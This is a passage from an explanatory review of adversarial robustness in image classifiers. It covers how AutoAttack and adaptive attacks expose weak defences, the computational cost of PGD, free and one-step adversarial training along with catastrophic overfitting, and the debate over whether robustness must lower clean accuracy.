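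Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. A month later, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, which automates as much of the work as possible. Its four attacks need no tuning:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a new loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels.
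- FAB (fast adaptive boundary), a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change, again for 100 steps towards each of nine labels.
- Square Attack, the random search that needs only the network's outputs, with 5,000 queries.

The new loss addresses the weakness that defensive distillation had exposed. In its basic form, it is

−(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the correct label's logit and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and leaves the loss unchanged. For both sets of logits in the distillation example, 5, 1, 0 and 500, 100, 0, it equals −0.8. Square Attack covers the remaining cases, where no loss gives a useful gradient.

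Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended networks from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 networks. Some of those papers had tried to follow the 2019 guidelines. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, which fits with Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion, since a fixed set of attacks can expose careless testing but can't adapt to a new defence.

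### Is testing more reliable now?

AutoAttack has made scores easier to compare. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of the RobustBench ranking, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to meet the 2019 checklist. Even so, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, find many tests unreliable because of mismatched models, unchecked code and unequal amounts of computation. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also stresses that scores depend on an attack's settings and implementation.

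Old failures have also reappeared in newer defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, covers recent work on diffusion purification, in which an image generator removes noise from a picture before the network classifies it. Testers had overestimated this defence's robustness because they ran its random process only once and used faulty gradients through its many steps. They had made similar mistakes with the randomised and looping defences of 2018. Even TRADES, a respected form of adversarial training, masks gradients at certain settings.

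*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break new defences, though the three studies it cites for this date from 2017 to 2020. More recently, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis had shown over thirty published defences to be ineffective. They also ran into the old problem of missing or unusable code. They could run the code for only 46 of 211 varied defence papers with public code, after a few hours' work on each.

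They mainly wanted to see whether AI agents could write the attacks. One agent broke 75% of defences rewritten to be easy to study, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. The best result on the original code was 21%. These models were from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do. If agents become good at this, adaptive testing could be routine for every new defence, despite Tramèr and colleagues' doubts about automating it.

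### Cheap tests and cheap defences

A defence that seems to have few drawbacks may only have been tested against a weak attack. Ensemble diversity, another of the thirteen defences, trains several networks to assign different probabilities to the wrong labels. Its inventors reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps. Tramèr and colleagues gradually improved the attack on the same trained networks.

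| Attack | Gradient passes per picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps, as in the original test | 10 | 48% |
| PGD, 10 steps, each three times as large | 10 | 26% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 50 | 20% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 250 | 10% |
| PGD, 250 steps, three runs | 750 | 7% |

A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified picture and works back towards the original, lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it lowered accuracy to zero. A better step size removed nearly half of the apparent robustness without extra computation. Removing most of the rest took 75 times as many passes as the original test.

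Thorough testing takes enough computation to make shortcuts tempting. Papernot and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on 50,000 pictures for 50 rounds, or 2.5 million gradient passes. The two Auto-PGD attacks in AutoAttack take up to 1,000 passes per picture, or up to 10 million for the full set of 10,000 test pictures. Testing such a network can therefore take four times as much computation as training it.

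A defence that uses a lot of computation can still fail. One of the thirteen defences compared each picture with noisy copies of itself and rejected it if the predictions shifted too much. A more elaborate version ran the network on thousands of noisy copies to classify a single picture. The defence's inventors reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues then altered pictures so that their logits, averaged over the noise, resembled those of an ordinary picture from another class. These pictures fooled the classifier every time and were never detected.

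## How much computation does adversarial training take?

Adversarial training performed better than any other defence in the tests of 2018, but it is slow because the defender has to attack every training picture before the network learns from it. On CIFAR-10, the standard version takes about seven times as long as ordinary training. Since 2019, researchers have removed most of this extra time, but much of the saving comes from techniques that also speed up ordinary training. Networks trained with the fastest methods can also suddenly lose all their robustness.

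### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget. The network should then

minimise, over θ, the average over all (x, y) of max{ L(θ, x + δ, y) : δ ∈ S }.

Here S is the set of permitted changes and δ is one of them. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network to withstand the attack. The statistician Abraham Wald studied problems of this form around 1940. If the worst-case loss on a picture is below 0.69, the network is guaranteed to give the correct label more than half of the probability, whichever permitted change the attacker makes.

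The defender approximates the inner maximum with PGD:

1. Take a batch of training pictures, such as 128.
2. Starting from a random point within the budget around each picture, run K steps of PGD against the current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered pictures with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
4. Discard the altered pictures and take the next batch.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. They ran only one attack each time a picture came up, because the next attack on it would begin from a new random start.

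Adversarial training with K PGD steps takes K + 1 gradient passes for every one in ordinary training, because each step takes one pass and the weight update takes another. PGD-7 therefore takes eight. In CIFAR-10, an epoch is one run through 50,000 training images, so 200 epochs take 10 million gradient passes with ordinary training and 80 million with PGD-7. The defender can't save passes by storing the altered images, because they were computed for weights that have since changed.

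### Does the weight update go in the right direction?

Step 3 treats the adversarial example as fixed, but changing the weights also changes which example is worst, so a step that lowers the loss on the old example might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which it does. If the loss is smooth in the weights and exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at x + δ*, so the defender can treat δ* as fixed when taking a very small step.

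Real networks do not meet these conditions. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and increase linearly for positive ones, so the loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that training practically never lands on a kink. PGD also finds only a local maximum of the loss, but they argue that the update still helps against an attacker confined to the region around that maximum. However, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which a wrong maximiser gives a gradient of zero, so training stops even though a harmful change to the input exists.

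Ties between adversarial examples cause a further problem, which Latorre and colleagues pointed out and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) restates. Suppose two changes to a picture both give a loss of 2.0, and PGD finds only one of them. An update that lowers the loss on that one to 1.9 might raise the loss on the other to 2.1, which makes the worst case worse. Mądry and colleagues' proof does not account for this. It shows that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, but with ties, the loss need not fall when they move the opposite way. Near-ties may be common, since Mądry and colleagues' runs from 100,000 starting points found many separate peaks of almost equal height. Latorre and colleagues' remedy combines the gradients from several adversarial examples of the same picture, which would add to the number of passes.

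In practice, the worst-case loss measured with PGD falls steadily during training. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) concede in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that the theorem "does not strictly apply", but say the method works well against the kind of change used in training. Test results therefore support adversarial training more than the theorem does.

### Training on one-step examples

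The earliest practical version took much less computation. Szegedy and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples in 2013, but finding them with L-BFGS took too long for extensive experiments. FGSM was fast enough that Goodfellow and colleagues could recompute the examples as the weights changed. They trained an MNIST network on the average of two losses, one for the original picture and one for its FGSM version, and the network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

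Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used 50 machines to apply adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). In every batch of 32 pictures, they replaced 16 with one-step adversarial versions, which pushed the network towards the label to which it gave the lowest probability. They then tested the network with the same one-step attack and with a version that took up to 20 steps.

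| Budget, in brightness steps | Trained network, one-step attack | Trained network, many-step attack | Ordinary network, many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5% | 29.1% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 74.0% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 74.5% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 73.9% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

The network was nearly as accurate against single-step attacks as on unaltered pictures, but it was hardly better than a network with no defence against attacks that took many steps.

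Kurakin and colleagues, and later Mądry and colleagues, found that networks trained with FGSM could classify FGSM examples more accurately than the originals. Kurakin and colleagues called this "label leaking", because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step and the network can learn to infer the label from the resulting example. The effect disappeared with attacks that did not use the correct label.

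Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, identified a more general flaw. One-step training rewards a low loss on whatever example the single step produces. A network can achieve this by withstanding harmful changes, or by bending its loss surface near each picture so that the slope there leads the attack to a harmless change. The second solution, a form of gradient masking, gives no protection against an attacker who takes smaller steps.

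PGD training prevents this, because an attack that recomputes the slope along the way is harder to mislead. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network therefore withstood attacks that had completely defeated their FGSM-trained copy. But PGD training takes much longer. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a wide residual network took 780 minutes (13 hours) to train normally and 5,418 minutes (nearly four days) with PGD-7. The ratio is 6.9, a little below the eight predicted from the number of passes.

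### ImageNet on 128 processors

At this rate, few groups could run PGD training on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) were the first to do it, in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, using ten-step attacks and 53 machines with one graphics processor (GPU) each. Training took about six days, or roughly 7,600 GPU-hours. The network was only 3.9% accurate against attacks that aimed for a chosen wrong label with a budget of 16/255. Adding a penalty for giving different logits to a picture and its adversarial version raised this to 27.9%, but later attacks defeated that defence.

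Months later, in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) used 128 newer GPUs to train networks against 30-step attacks. A 101-layer network took 38 hours and a 152-layer one took 52, or about 4,900 and 6,700 GPU-hours. With the same perturbation limit and kind of attack as in Kannan and colleagues' tests, the larger network kept 52.5% accuracy against ten-step attacks and 39.2% against 2,000-step attacks.

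The two projects used similar amounts of GPU time, though on different hardware, so computation alone does not explain the gap between 3.9% and 52.5%. Kannan and colleagues trained on a mixture of altered and unaltered pictures, while Xie and colleagues trained only on altered ones, with three times as many attack steps and larger batches. Neither group tested which of these differences mattered.

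### "Free" training

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that PGD training throws away useful work. A backward pass can produce the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels together, but standard training uses only one of them each time. Their "free" method uses both:

1. Take a batch of pictures and add the current perturbation δ, which is zero at the start of training.
2. Run the network forward and backward once, and keep both gradients.
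3. Use the weight gradient to update the weights.
4. Use the pixel gradient to move δ by a full step of ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the budget.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on the same batch until it has had m passes in all.
6. Go on to the next batch, keeping δ as the starting perturbation.

"Adversarial Training for Free!" trains on each batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training. PGD-7 training uses seven passes to improve the attack and an eighth to update the network, whereas with m = 8 every pass does both. The shortcut has drawbacks. Each update to the perturbation δ is computed from weights that the same pass has just replaced, and the perturbation carried over from one batch to the next was made for different images. Repeating the same images also lowers clean accuracy if m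 is large.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

At m = 8, free training took five minutes longer than ordinary training, and its robust accuracy was one percentage point higher than PGD-7's. Over five runs, free training's robust accuracy varied by about 0.2 points.

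The method also made adversarial training on ImageNet feasible on a single workstation. Shafahi and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on four GPUs in less than 50 hours, and it kept 43.4% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. This took about 200 GPU-hours, compared with thousands for Xie and colleagues, but part of the saving came from an easier task. The perturbation budget was 2/255 instead of 16/255, although the attacker could aim for any wrong label, which makes defence harder.

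A direct comparison on ImageNet was less favourable to free training. At 4/255, free training gave the 50-layer network 31.8% robust accuracy in 3,016 minutes, while training with two PGD steps gave 36.3% in 10,435 minutes. Free training of a 152-layer network reached 36.0%, but it took about 2.4 times as long as for the 50-layer one, which uses up more than half of the time saved. The larger network also takes more computation to run after training.

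### One step from a random start

In January 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter asked in *Fast Is Better Than Free* why free training worked when FGSM training had failed, given that both take full-sized single steps. They suspected the starting point made the difference. Free training starts from the previous batch's perturbation, while FGSM training starts from the unaltered picture.

"Fast is better than free" (Wong et al., 2020) describes a method that picks a random point within the perturbation budget ε, takes one attack step of size 1.25ε, clips the result to the budget and trains on it. This takes two gradient passes per picture, one for the attack and one for updating the weights. The paper tests the method on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using 50 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts.

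| Start of the single step | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The unaltered picture | 8/255 | 0.0% |
| The previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 42.4% |
| A random point | 8/255 | 44.0% |
| A random point | 10/255 | 46.1% |
| A random point | 16/255 | 0.0% |

Since FGSM is a weak attack, they also checked small MNIST networks with an exact solver, which proves whether any permitted change can alter the answer. At a budget of 0.1, the network trained with one-step FGSM was provably robust on 96.8% of digits, compared with 96.7% for one trained with PGD.

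On CIFAR-10, the method reached 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes. Mądry and colleagues' original training code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, so the new method was nearly 800 times faster.

### Where the savings came from

Most of that speed-up comes from changes unrelated to the attack. Wong and colleagues borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast and cheap training. One raises the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) steadily and then lowers it, which reduces the number of epochs needed. The other does much of the arithmetic at half the usual precision. They also used a smaller network than the original. They then applied the same changes to PGD-7 and free training and measured how long each method took to reach 45%. The fourth column is their epoch count for each method multiplied by the passes that method needs.

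| Method | Passes per picture in each epoch | Epochs | Total passes per picture | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 17.4 |
| One step, random start | 2 | 15 | 30 | 6.3 |

(For free training, 80 epochs means ten visits to each batch, with eight passes per visit.)

The times follow the pass counts almost exactly. In all three cases, one pass over the whole training set took about 13 seconds.

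Most of the speedup came from changes other than the switch to a single-step attack. With the attack unchanged, PGD-7 training time fell from 4,966 minutes to 17.5, a factor of 284, because training needed about 20 times fewer epochs and each epoch ran about 14 times faster. Replacing PGD-7 with the single step then made training only 2.8 times faster. Free training had seemed seven times faster than PGD-7, but it lost that advantage because it benefited less from the new learning-rate schedule.

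The two methods also differ in final accuracy, which the 45% target does not show. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD-7 for longer with the same techniques, it reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 68.8 minutes, while the single step reached 46.1% in 12.2 minutes. PGD-7 took more than five times as long, but its lead of 4.6 percentage points does not fit well with their claim that the single step is as effective as PGD. The PGD-7 rerun also beat the original network's 45.8%, under a stronger test and in about one seventieth of the time. Much of the original training time was therefore due to slow training methods rather than to the defence itself.

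The gain over free training was clearer on ImageNet. Wong and colleagues trained a 50-layer network in 12 hours on four GPUs, using smaller images in the early epochs. Free training took 52 hours on the same machine, and would have taken 39 with half-precision arithmetic. Against perturbations of up to 2/255, Wong and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 43.4%, compared with 43.3% for free training. At 4/255, free training was slightly more accurate, at 31.1% compared with 30.2%.

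### Catastrophic overfitting

The two results of 0.0% in the step-size tests come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes fairly robust at first. Then, within a couple of epochs, its accuracy under PGD falls to zero, even on the training pictures. Its accuracy under FGSM keeps rising, so a defender who monitors only the training loss won't notice the failure.

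Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of variety in the training examples. With a budget of 8, an FGSM step from the unaltered picture changes almost every pixel value by exactly +8 or −8. A step of 16 from a random start does the same, because even a change that starts at −8 reaches +8, and clipping reduces any larger change to +8. With a step of 10, a change that starts at −5 ends at +5, so training also includes smaller changes. A network trained only on full-size changes can learn to withstand those but not smaller ones. In support of this explanation, they found that PGD attacks on collapsed networks tend to use intermediate changes, while attacks on robust networks push most values to the limit.

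Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random start in 2017, but with a narrower range of starting points and a smaller step. When Wong and colleagues tested that method on MNIST with ten random seeds, robust accuracy averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Their own version averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

A quick check at the end of each epoch limits the damage. The defender runs five steps of PGD on a single training batch and stops training if accuracy has suddenly dropped. With this check, plain FGSM training reached 38.9% robust accuracy and the step of 16 reached 40.4%, but clean accuracy was only about 71%, compared with 84% for the version that did not collapse.

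### Cheap training in 2025 and 2026

Random starts turned out to be a less reliable fix than they had seemed. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with about twenty methods, running each method three times for 100 epochs, and tested the trained networks with AutoAttack. The table shows some of their results.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Seconds |
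|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 7,027 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 2,605 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 1,941 |
| Free | 44.3% | 1,979 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.3% | 6,954 |
| One step, random start | 43.1% | 1,902 |

Wong and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, which Pan and Yao take as a sign of catastrophic overfitting. N-FGSM, which draws its starting point from a range wider than the budget, had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. LIET, which Pan and Yao helped to develop, keeps information about the correct label out of the attack, much as Kurakin and colleagues recommended in 2016. It came within half a point of the best PGD result and took 37% as long.

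Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat PGD training. On CIFAR-10, this is true only when PGD is used without weight averaging, which means keeping a running average of the weights during training. Averaging improved PGD's result by six points and took 1% more time, a far larger improvement for the added time than any change to the attack gave. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, LIET slightly beat PGD with averaging, by 19.9% to 19.8%, in 40% of the time.

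Another way to save computation is to attack only some of the training pictures. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, ran ten-step PGD on a quarter of each batch, favouring pictures whose correct label scored only slightly higher than the next label. On CIFAR-10, this gave 40.3% robust accuracy, compared with 38.0% when they attacked every picture and 30.2% when they chose the quarter at random. Their other selection rule, which favoured pictures whose gradients agreed with the rest of the batch, gave only 32.2%.

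The method should take about a third of the usual time, judging by the number of passes. Each picture needs one ordinary pass, and a quarter of them need eleven more, an average of 3.75 instead of 11. The measured time fell by only 22%, from 256 to 199 minutes, although Ye and colleagues describe the speedup as "nearly" twofold. Their accuracy figures also need caution. An ordinary network still classified 11.6% of pictures correctly under their attack, whereas Shafahi and colleagues' ordinary network scored zero at the same budget. Their fully trained PGD network also scored well below the 50.7% that Wong and colleagues had reported, so the method has yet to beat a strong version of PGD training.

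Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, looked more closely at why one-step training collapses. They tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy was high at some sizes and very low at others, such as 2/255, a pattern they call "epsilon overfitting". Kurakin and colleagues had seen something similar on ImageNet, where networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that ε, so they chose a random ε for each picture.

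SORA adjusts the step size during training. It compares the gradient that produced the adversarial example with the gradient at that example, which the weight update provides almost for free. If the loss is nearly linear in between, the two gradients agree and a large step is safe. If they disagree, the surface is bending and a large step may jump over the harmful changes. The largest permitted step is

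α* = α₀/(1 − v), up to a limit of 2ε,

where v is a running average of the agreement and α₀ is a constant, set to 0.02. With no agreement (v = 0), the step is about 5/255. At v = 0.5, it doubles to about 10/255, and from about v = 0.68 it reaches the limit of 16/255. SORA then draws a separate step for each pixel value at random between zero and α*, which supplies the variety that plain FGSM lacks. A related measure of agreement also gives a warning. In one FGSM training run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

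On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest step almost throughout, so adjusting the step hardly mattered. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, SORA kept 35.5% accuracy there, while N-FGSM and another recent one-step method each kept 1.9%. The differences were smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA kept 18.6%, the other recent method 17.2% and N-FGSM 15.5%.

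A one-step method that is stable on CIFAR-10 can therefore collapse on other data. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods, but either found none that worked on PathMNIST or found settings that made the same method much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10. Testing each setting requires a separate training run, and the usual timings of fast methods include only the final run.

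## Does robustness lower accuracy on ordinary inputs?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' wide network classified 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training at 8/255. This drop of 7.9 percentage points means the network made 2.6 times as many mistakes on these pictures. Researchers agree that the loss occurs, but disagree about whether the data make it unavoidable or better training could remove it.

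### When the loss appears

The loss of accuracy grows with the perturbation budget. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained a narrower CIFAR-10 network at several budgets. They also trained on batches that were half unaltered and half adversarial, to test whether accuracy fell only because the network never saw unaltered pictures.

| ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy, all adversarial | Robust accuracy, all adversarial | Clean accuracy, half and half | Robust accuracy, half and half |
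|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 90.1% | 69.1% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 88.3% | 55.6% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 84.7% | 37.6% |

Ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8/255 lowered it. Mixing unaltered images into the training recovered about five of the lost percentage points, but accuracy on adversarial examples fell by about four.

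The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the size of the training set. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on only a few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added examples, the gain shrank and then became a loss. They compare adversarial training to data augmentation, the common practice of adding shifted or mirrored copies of the training pictures. Both train the network to ignore certain changes, which helps most when it has little other data to learn from. The loss was largest on large training sets, the opposite of what we would expect if a shortage of data were its only cause.

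### A case where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues proved that for some data, no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Their example has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, which is at least ½, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

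Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. Their mean becomes −0.03y, and the classifier that averages them is now right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

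The theorem extends this to every classifier. Say the weak features indicate +1 if their mean is η and −1 if it is −η. Let A be the probability that the classifier outputs the opposite label to the one the weak features indicate, given that the strong and weak features indicate the same label. Let B be the same probability given that they indicate different labels.

Without an attack, the weak features point to the correct label, so the classifier is wrong exactly when it goes against them. The strong feature agrees with them with probability p, which gives

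clean error = pA + (1 − p)B.

After the attack, the weak features point to the wrong label, so the classifier is right exactly when it goes against them. The strong feature now agrees with them only when it is wrong itself, which has probability 1 − p. This gives

accuracy under attack = (1 − p)A + pB.

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives p²A/(1 − p) + pB. Because p is at least ½, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this product is at least as large as the accuracy under attack. If the clean error is at most δ, then

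robust accuracy ≤ pδ/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. This limit rises by 19 points for each point of clean accuracy the defender gives up, to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches that last limit. More training data cannot raise these limits, because they follow from the data distribution.

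Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on ε. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels was robust. Adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robust accuracy. This result supports the mechanism on simple data but does not show that the limit applies to photographs.

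### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave defenders a way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. They start from the identity

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can move across the decision boundary.

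Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error. It looks for the network f that minimises the average over the training pictures of

L(f(x), y) + β · max{ L(f(x), f(x′)) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }.

Here f(x) is the network's output for the original picture x, f(x′) is its output for an altered version, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The first term rewards the correct answer on the original. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for x and x′, whether or not the output for x was correct. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the second term counts. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training. A very large β favours a network that gives every picture the same answer, because no attacker can change that answer.

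The defender finds x′ with PGD, as in standard adversarial training. The search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of x, because the second term is at its minimum at x and its gradient there is zero.

Zhang and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255 and attacked them with PGD-20. They used smaller attack steps than Mądry and colleagues had used to test their own network, which explains the slightly different result for that network.

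| Training | Clean accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 12.7% | 40.3% | 47.0% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 39.5% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.9% | 15.1% | 28.3% | 56.6% |

Raising β in TRADES from 1 to 6 added 3.7 points of natural error but removed 11.2 points of boundary error, so robust accuracy rose by 7.5 points. At β = 1, TRADES had higher natural and robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network, which suggests that some of the earlier drop in accuracy came from the training method. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered TRADES's robust accuracy by only about 0.2 points. However, all these tests used PGD, and TRADES masks gradients at some settings, so AutoAttack would be a more reliable test.

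As robust accuracy rises, each additional point requires giving up more clean accuracy. On a smaller 18-layer network, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising β from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a further 5.3 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues think this is because digits are easier to classify.

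### Does the theorem's attack change the true label?

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object to the attack in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem. They count an altered input as an adversarial example only if its original label is still the most probable label for an input like it. If an input with label +1 happens to have a strong feature of −1, reversing its weak features makes it look like a typical member of class −1. The best possible answer is then −1, so the altered input is not an adversarial example under their definition.

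With many weak features, the objection holds even when the strong feature is right. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the reversed features typically favour the wrong label by a factor of e¹⁸ (about 66 million), while the strong feature favours the correct label by a factor of 19.

Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on their definition. Tsipras and colleagues score the classifier against the label the input had before the attack, the usual way to measure robust accuracy. For photographs, this seems the better choice. Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned to recognise cats from altered pictures of birds. People still see birds in these pictures, even though the changes contain patterns typical of cats. The objection therefore does not refute the bound, but it does show that the example is strange, because the attacker can change nearly all the evidence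 about the label.

Stutz and colleagues also tested whether accuracy and robustness conflict. One of their datasets, FONTS, consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because they generated the letters themselves, they knew exactly which pictures were possible. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures and attacked them with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Without adversarial training, networks trained on more pictures made fewer errors on ordinary inputs but were about as easy to fool as those trained on fewer.

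This contradicts the idea that a network must become more fragile as it becomes more accurate. But it is weak evidence on whether defences lower accuracy, because ordinary networks had almost no robustness to lose against perturbations this large. In the tests of simple fully connected networks, for example, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time, whatever the network's error rate.

Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial training on FONTS matched the clean accuracy of ordinary training when it had 1.5 to 2 times as many pictures. The possible picture closest to an adversarial example was almost always the original, so the attacks had added patterns that no real letter contains. They suggest that adversarial training needs more data because the network has to learn to ignore these patterns as well as to tell the letters apart. The accuracy gap may still remain when both methods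 use the larger training set, since ordinary training also benefits from extra pictures.

### How far apart are the classes?

Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example of an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε and label the strips alternately positive and negative. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs, but every point is within ε of a strip with the other label, so an attacker who can move points by up to ε can always cause an error. A classifier that labels every point positive is right only half the time, but no attack can change its output. The conflict arises because the classes are so close together that the attacker can move any point from one to the other.

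Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real pictures are this close. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture to the nearest training picture with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet pictures into a few broad classes.

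| Dataset | Twice the usual budget (2ε) | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Once a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures are excluded, all the measured distances between pictures from different classes are more than twice the attacker's budget. On CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures from different classes differ by about 54 brightness steps in at least one value, while changing both pictures by the full budget could close a gap of only 16.

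When classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r by giving each input the label of the nearest class. An input moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. On CIFAR-10, r is about 27/255, more than three times the largest change usually allowed in attacks.

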